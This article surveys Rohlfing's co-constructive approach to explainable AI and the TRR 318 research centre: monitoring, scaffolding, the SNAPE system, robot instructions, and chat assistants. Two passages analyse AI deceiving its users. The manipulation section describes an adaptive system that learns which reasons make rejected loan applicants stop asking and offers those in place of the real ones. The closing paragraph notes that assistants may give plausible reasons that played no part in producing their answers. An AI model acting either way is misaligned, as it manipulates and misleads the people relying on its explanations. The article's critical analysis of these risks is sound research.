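Parents who teach a child a word or an action watch how she reacts and adjust what they do next. *Explanation as a Social Practice*, which Rohlfing wrote with nineteen colleagues from Paderborn and Bielefeld, proposed that AI systems should explain their outputs in much the same way. The paper appeared online in December 2020 and in print in September 2021. Rohlfing's coauthors included Wrede and Grimminger, as well as four people who became close collaborators: the computer scientists Philipp Cimiano and Stefan Kopp from Bielefeld and the psychologists Heike Buhl and Ingrid Scharlau from Paderborn.

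At the time, explainable AI consisted largely of methods for showing what had influenced an output. When a program rejects a loan application, for example, such a method can score each fact about the applicant by how much it counted for or against her.

Rohlfing and her co-authors saw three limitations in explainable AI research. Researchers treated the person receiving the explanation as passive, and aimed for one complete and accurate description of the system for every reader. Those who did consider the person mostly personalised the explanation to characteristics such as expertise, and did not follow how the person's understanding changed during the explanation. Researchers also assumed that everyone knew beforehand what needed explaining, whereas in everyday life people often discover what they don't understand only after someone has begun to explain.

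According to the paper, interest in explainability was growing because even experts could no longer follow how neural networks reached their outputs, and because the European Union's data protection regulation had created a demand for transparency about automated decisions. In TRR 318's 2026 announcement *Toward a More Social Approach to AI Research*, Rohlfing gave a reason closer to her own training, saying that XAI often leaves out social aspects "because they are difficult for technology developers to grasp".

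### How a user can change an explanation

In the paper's main example, a program compares a jobseeker with others like her and recommends an unusual combination of courses. Suppose the courses are in bookkeeping and health services, and she asks why. The program replies that people with similar work histories found jobs after taking both. She says that she could never be a nurse. The program detects a misunderstanding and adds that hospitals also need billing staff. She had not thought of that, and asks whether she could take the courses in the evenings.

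Here the program is the explainer and the woman is the explainee. When the program registers her remark about nursing as a misunderstanding, it is monitoring, which means observing and evaluating a partner's reactions during an explanation. When it adds one fact that builds on what she already knows about hospitals, it is scaffolding, which means giving step-by-step support suited to what she can already understand. The two co-construct the explanation, meaning they shape it together during the exchange. By the end, even the subject has changed, from why the program recommended the courses to whether she can take them.

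The paper also formalizes this idea. C is what the explainee understands at a given moment, and G is what she should come to understand. The explainer can only estimate C from her reactions. It compares this estimate, M(C), with G and chooses the next step to reduce the difference. Both M(C) and G can change during the conversation. Rohlfing and her co-authors leave open how an explainer works out the difference and which signals it should rely on.

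The idea of scaffolding comes from research on children, including a 1976 paper by Bruner, David Wood and Gail Ross. Rohlfing and her co-authors extend it to adults and include the help that the explainee gives the explainer. They describe explaining as a social practice in which people usually establish that a topic matters, then settle what needs explaining, explain it, close the subject and return to other talk. This sequence resembles a pragmatic frame.

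Little of the paper's evidence came from explanations. Its most striking figure is from a 2004 experiment by Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych, in which one partner told the other how to build a Lego model. Pairs who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. But mistakes in a Lego model are visible, whereas a jobseeker can misunderstand a recommendation without anyone noticing.

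### TRR 318

Cimiano became deputy spokesperson of the research centre when it began in July 2021. The DFG's record of TRR 318 lists Rohlfing as joint head of two research projects. In A01, she, Buhl and Kopp study how to adapt explanations to the explainee. In A05, she, Scharlau and Wrede study how a robot can guide a person's attention while explaining. Amit Singh joined A05 as a doctoral researcher in psycholinguistics, supervised by all three. Grimminger is joint head of a project on monitoring, and Suzana Alpsancar, a philosopher at Paderborn, is joint head of one on the ethics of explainable AI.

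The first phase ended in December 2025. In *Looking Back on the First Funding Phase*, a TRR 318 podcast episode that Wrede moderated, Rohlfing and Cimiano discussed how their view of co-construction had developed. The second phase runs from January 2026 to June 2029 and, according to TRR 318's *Newsletter 2026 02* (2026), involves about 75 researchers from seven disciplines. It focuses on context, and according to Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2*, the researchers want systems that work out with the user which circumstances matter. For instance, the jobseeker's free evenings became relevant only when she mentioned them.

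### Who talks when people explain

Many interactive XAI systems give an explanation first and then let the user ask questions. In 2022, Josephine Fisher, a psycholinguist in Rohlfing's group, and her colleagues examined whether people do the same. They recorded eleven consultations at a Bielefeld hospital in which doctors explained an operation to children and their parents or guardians. The researchers coded a stretch of talk as dialogue if several people took turns. They coded it as monologue if one person held the floor, even if someone else said "mhm".

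On average, 73.5 percent of an explanation was monologue and 26.5 percent was dialogue. The two alternated throughout, and the opening monologue was the longest stretch in only three consultations. Doctors started most of the monologues and families started most of the dialogues, although doctors opened a dialogue at least once in ten of the eleven consultations. In one case, a parent interrupted to check that another doctor had already tried the procedure, and the surgeon then explained why that attempt had failed.

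This is good evidence against building systems that explain first and take questions later, but weaker evidence for co-construction. The families mostly listened, and the researchers counted even an "mhm" as a contribution because it signals that the doctor can go on. The researchers did not test whether families understood more when there was more dialogue. The families also had to consent to the operation, which may have prompted questions that people would not ask elsewhere.

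People also do not always notice what their listener wants to know. In September 2026, Paderborn University announced a study by some of Rohlfing's TRR 318 colleagues, in which she was not involved. In *Navigating the dual nature*, Lohmer, Kern and colleagues had 72 people explain the board game Quarto to partners who had been briefed to show an interest either in how the game works or in its point. The explainers recognised an interest in the point of the game, but they judged their partners' interest in how it works to be the same in both groups. Human explainers are therefore an imperfect model for a machine that is supposed to adapt to its listener.

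### "Don't swirl, but shake"

In A05, Rohlfing and her colleagues study instructions that mention what not to do. Groß, Singh and colleagues (2023) had a robot instruct people to make particular gestures. People matched the model more closely when the instruction included a negation, and they rated these contrastive explanations as more helpful. After several repetitions, they did about equally well with and without a negation.

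In *Contrastive Verbal Guidance*, Singh and Rohlfing (2025) examined attention and memory with a task reminiscent of Rohlfing's first research topic. Adults watched a ball take two successive paths, each either "over" or "under", before reaching a goal. The second path was either the same as the first or its opposite, and an eye tracker recorded where people looked.

In the first experiment, 35 participants received an instruction before each path. Positive instructions helped people recall the action. When the paths were opposites, a negative instruction for the second (in effect, "not over") worked equally well. In the second experiment, people heard the instructions while the ball was moving. Positive instructions then suited identical paths, and a positive instruction followed by a negative one particularly suited opposite paths. But instructions during the movement also drew more attention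 to the goal, and people who attended more to the goal took in less detail of what happened on the way.

So negation seems to help memory when there is a real contrast to point out, but not in general, and the timing matters. A robot would therefore need to estimate what the person is doing or expecting before it said "not that". Bielefeld University's *Robot Nao as an attentive explainer* (2025) describes a model from A05 that selects Nao's instructions based on the person's earlier behaviour and probable cognitive state.

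### A program that estimates what its listener knows

Researchers in A01 developed SNAPE, a system that adapts a spoken or written explanation while giving it. *SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025) describes a version that explains Quarto. The system adapts to four features of the listener: her expertise, her cognitive load (how much of her working memory the task takes up), her attentiveness and her cooperativeness (her willingness to show whether she has understood). Rohlfing is not an author of the paper, but the system builds on the 2020 framework.

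After each reaction, the program updates its estimates of these features and of how well she understood the fact it just explained. It then simulates possible next moves and selects the most promising. It might add detail for an expert, or draw a comparison with something she knows.

The program updates its estimates using the rules of probability. For illustration, suppose that experts react positively to 60 percent of statements and novices to 30 percent, and that the listener is at first equally likely to be either. After one "yes", the probability that she is an expert rises from 50 to 67 percent, and after a second it reaches 80 percent. If she then says nothing after the next statement, it falls to 70 percent. The full model also allows the features to change over time and to affect one another.

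The link between positive reactions and expertise comes from an earlier study, in which people who considered themselves more expert gave more positive feedback. A polite novice who keeps saying "yes" could therefore pass for an expert, and each "yes" would raise the program's estimate of what she has understood. Rohlfing had encountered a similar problem with toddlers, who could put a cup in the right place without knowing the preposition.

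Another difficulty for the program is that a "yes" or a nod does not reveal what kind of understanding someone has. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023), which Rohlfing co-wrote, distinguishes comprehension, or knowing that something is so, from enabledness, or knowing how to do something. Either can be shallow or deep. In one example, a student reads a short computer program that prints the song "99 Bottles". With shallow comprehension she knows that it will print the song, while with deep enabledness she can rewrite it so that the last verse does not say "1 bottles".

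Robrecht and colleagues tested their version on five simulated listeners. The program developed a different strategy for each and adjusted when a listener's behaviour changed. Whether this helps people understand can only be tested with people. An earlier version improved real users' understanding, though it did not yet estimate all four features.

### AI systems as "marginal agents"

In 2023, researchers from several countries met at Shonan in Japan to discuss how AI systems could fit explanations to different users. The meeting led to *Social explainable AI* (2026), an open-access book that Rohlfing edited with Alpsancar, Kary Främling, Brian Lim and Kirsten Thommes. The editors define social explainable AI, or sXAI, as systems that adapt interactively to users so that system and user develop a satisfactory explanation together.

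If a system contributes to an explanation, it may also bear some responsibility for what follows. In the book's chapter *Responsibilities in sXAI*, Rohlfing, Alpsancar and Schulte (2026) expect people to treat adaptive systems as partners and react to them somewhat as they do to other people. For instance, a user might resent a system that withheld an important fact. Rohlfing and her colleagues argue that people can expect such a system to act responsibly within its role, but that its limited capacity to deal with norms makes it a "marginal agent". Human partners can scaffold such an agent's abilities, much as adults do for a child.

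Their approach draws on the philosopher David Shoemaker's *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015), which deals with people who can be held responsible in some ways but not in others. Shoemaker distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. Roughly, an action is attributable to someone if it reflects what she cares about. She is answerable for it if she can give her reasons, and accountable if others can fairly blame her for how she treated them. Rohlfing and her co-authors use these three kinds to organise responsibility for decisions people make with the help of AI.

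Answerability seems to fit an explaining system best, as long as the reasons it gives are the real ones. Accountability is harder to apply. If a bank's system unfairly rejects a loan application, blaming the system does nothing for the applicant, and calling it a partner may help the bank avoid blame. The comparison with children is also limited, because adults scaffold a child's sense of responsibility in the expectation that she will one day take responsibility herself, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a system.

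### The same signals can help to mislead

The book's last chapter is about manipulation and deception, and it treats adaptivity and social interaction as possible means of both. Suppose a bank wants rejected applicants to stop asking questions. A system that tracks their reactions could learn which reasons make people give up, and offer those instead of the actual reasons for the rejection. SNAPE raises its estimate of a listener's understanding when the listener reacts positively, and the bank could use the same reactions to measure how well people are accepting its decisions.

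How to prevent this depends partly on what counts as manipulation, and the chapter reviews several philosophical accounts. If manipulation has to be covert, a bank could avoid it by telling applicants how the system adapts to them. But if influencing people without caring whether they get good reasons is enough to count as manipulation, such a notice would change little.

Explanations that never adapt can also mislead, but their designers do not get feedback from each user on what works. The problem also affects the definition of sXAI, since a user can be satisfied with a false explanation. It would be safer to judge these systems by whether users can detect a wrong output than by whether users are satisfied. Scharlau and the computer scientist Barbara Hammer lead a TRR 318 project on "healthy distrust" in explanations.

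### What chat assistants change

ChatGPT appeared sixteen months after the centre began its work. Anyone could now ask a machine a follow-up question, or tell it that an answer made no sense and get a simpler one. In *Developing explanations together*, an interview with Kristina Nienhaus in September 2025, Cimiano called this a huge challenge for the centre, which quickly formed a working group on it. He also said that such assistants "don't really understand who is asking or why". In the same interview, Rohlfing said that an understandable output is not enough and that users should be able to shape the interaction instead of passively receiving information.

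Cimiano's remark is too sweeping if it means that assistants cannot take account of the person. A user who says she is a nurse will usually get a different answer from one who says he is twelve, and by 2026 widely used assistants could also draw on earlier conversations. The remark is more convincing as a claim about monitoring. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models* (2025), a study from the centre, had people discuss a topic with language models. The models asked questions to check understanding, which could help, but they had limited success in tracking what a person had understood and adapting to it. Those models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

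TRR 318 has since started two projects on the subject. In B07, researchers analyse conversations to see how people obtain explanations from language models and learn to judge the answers. In C07, they try to adapt the models to detect what a user has understood and where she is still unsure. C07's aims suggest that the centre considered monitoring unsolved at the start of 2026, but they don't show what the latest assistants can do.

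In 2020, XAI lacked conversation with users. AI assistants now converse easily, which has made a different problem more pressing. When a user asks why an assistant gave a certain answer, it may give a plausible reason that had no part in producing that answer. The user can question the reason, ask for an example and come to understand it fully, and still be wrong about how the system reached its answer.
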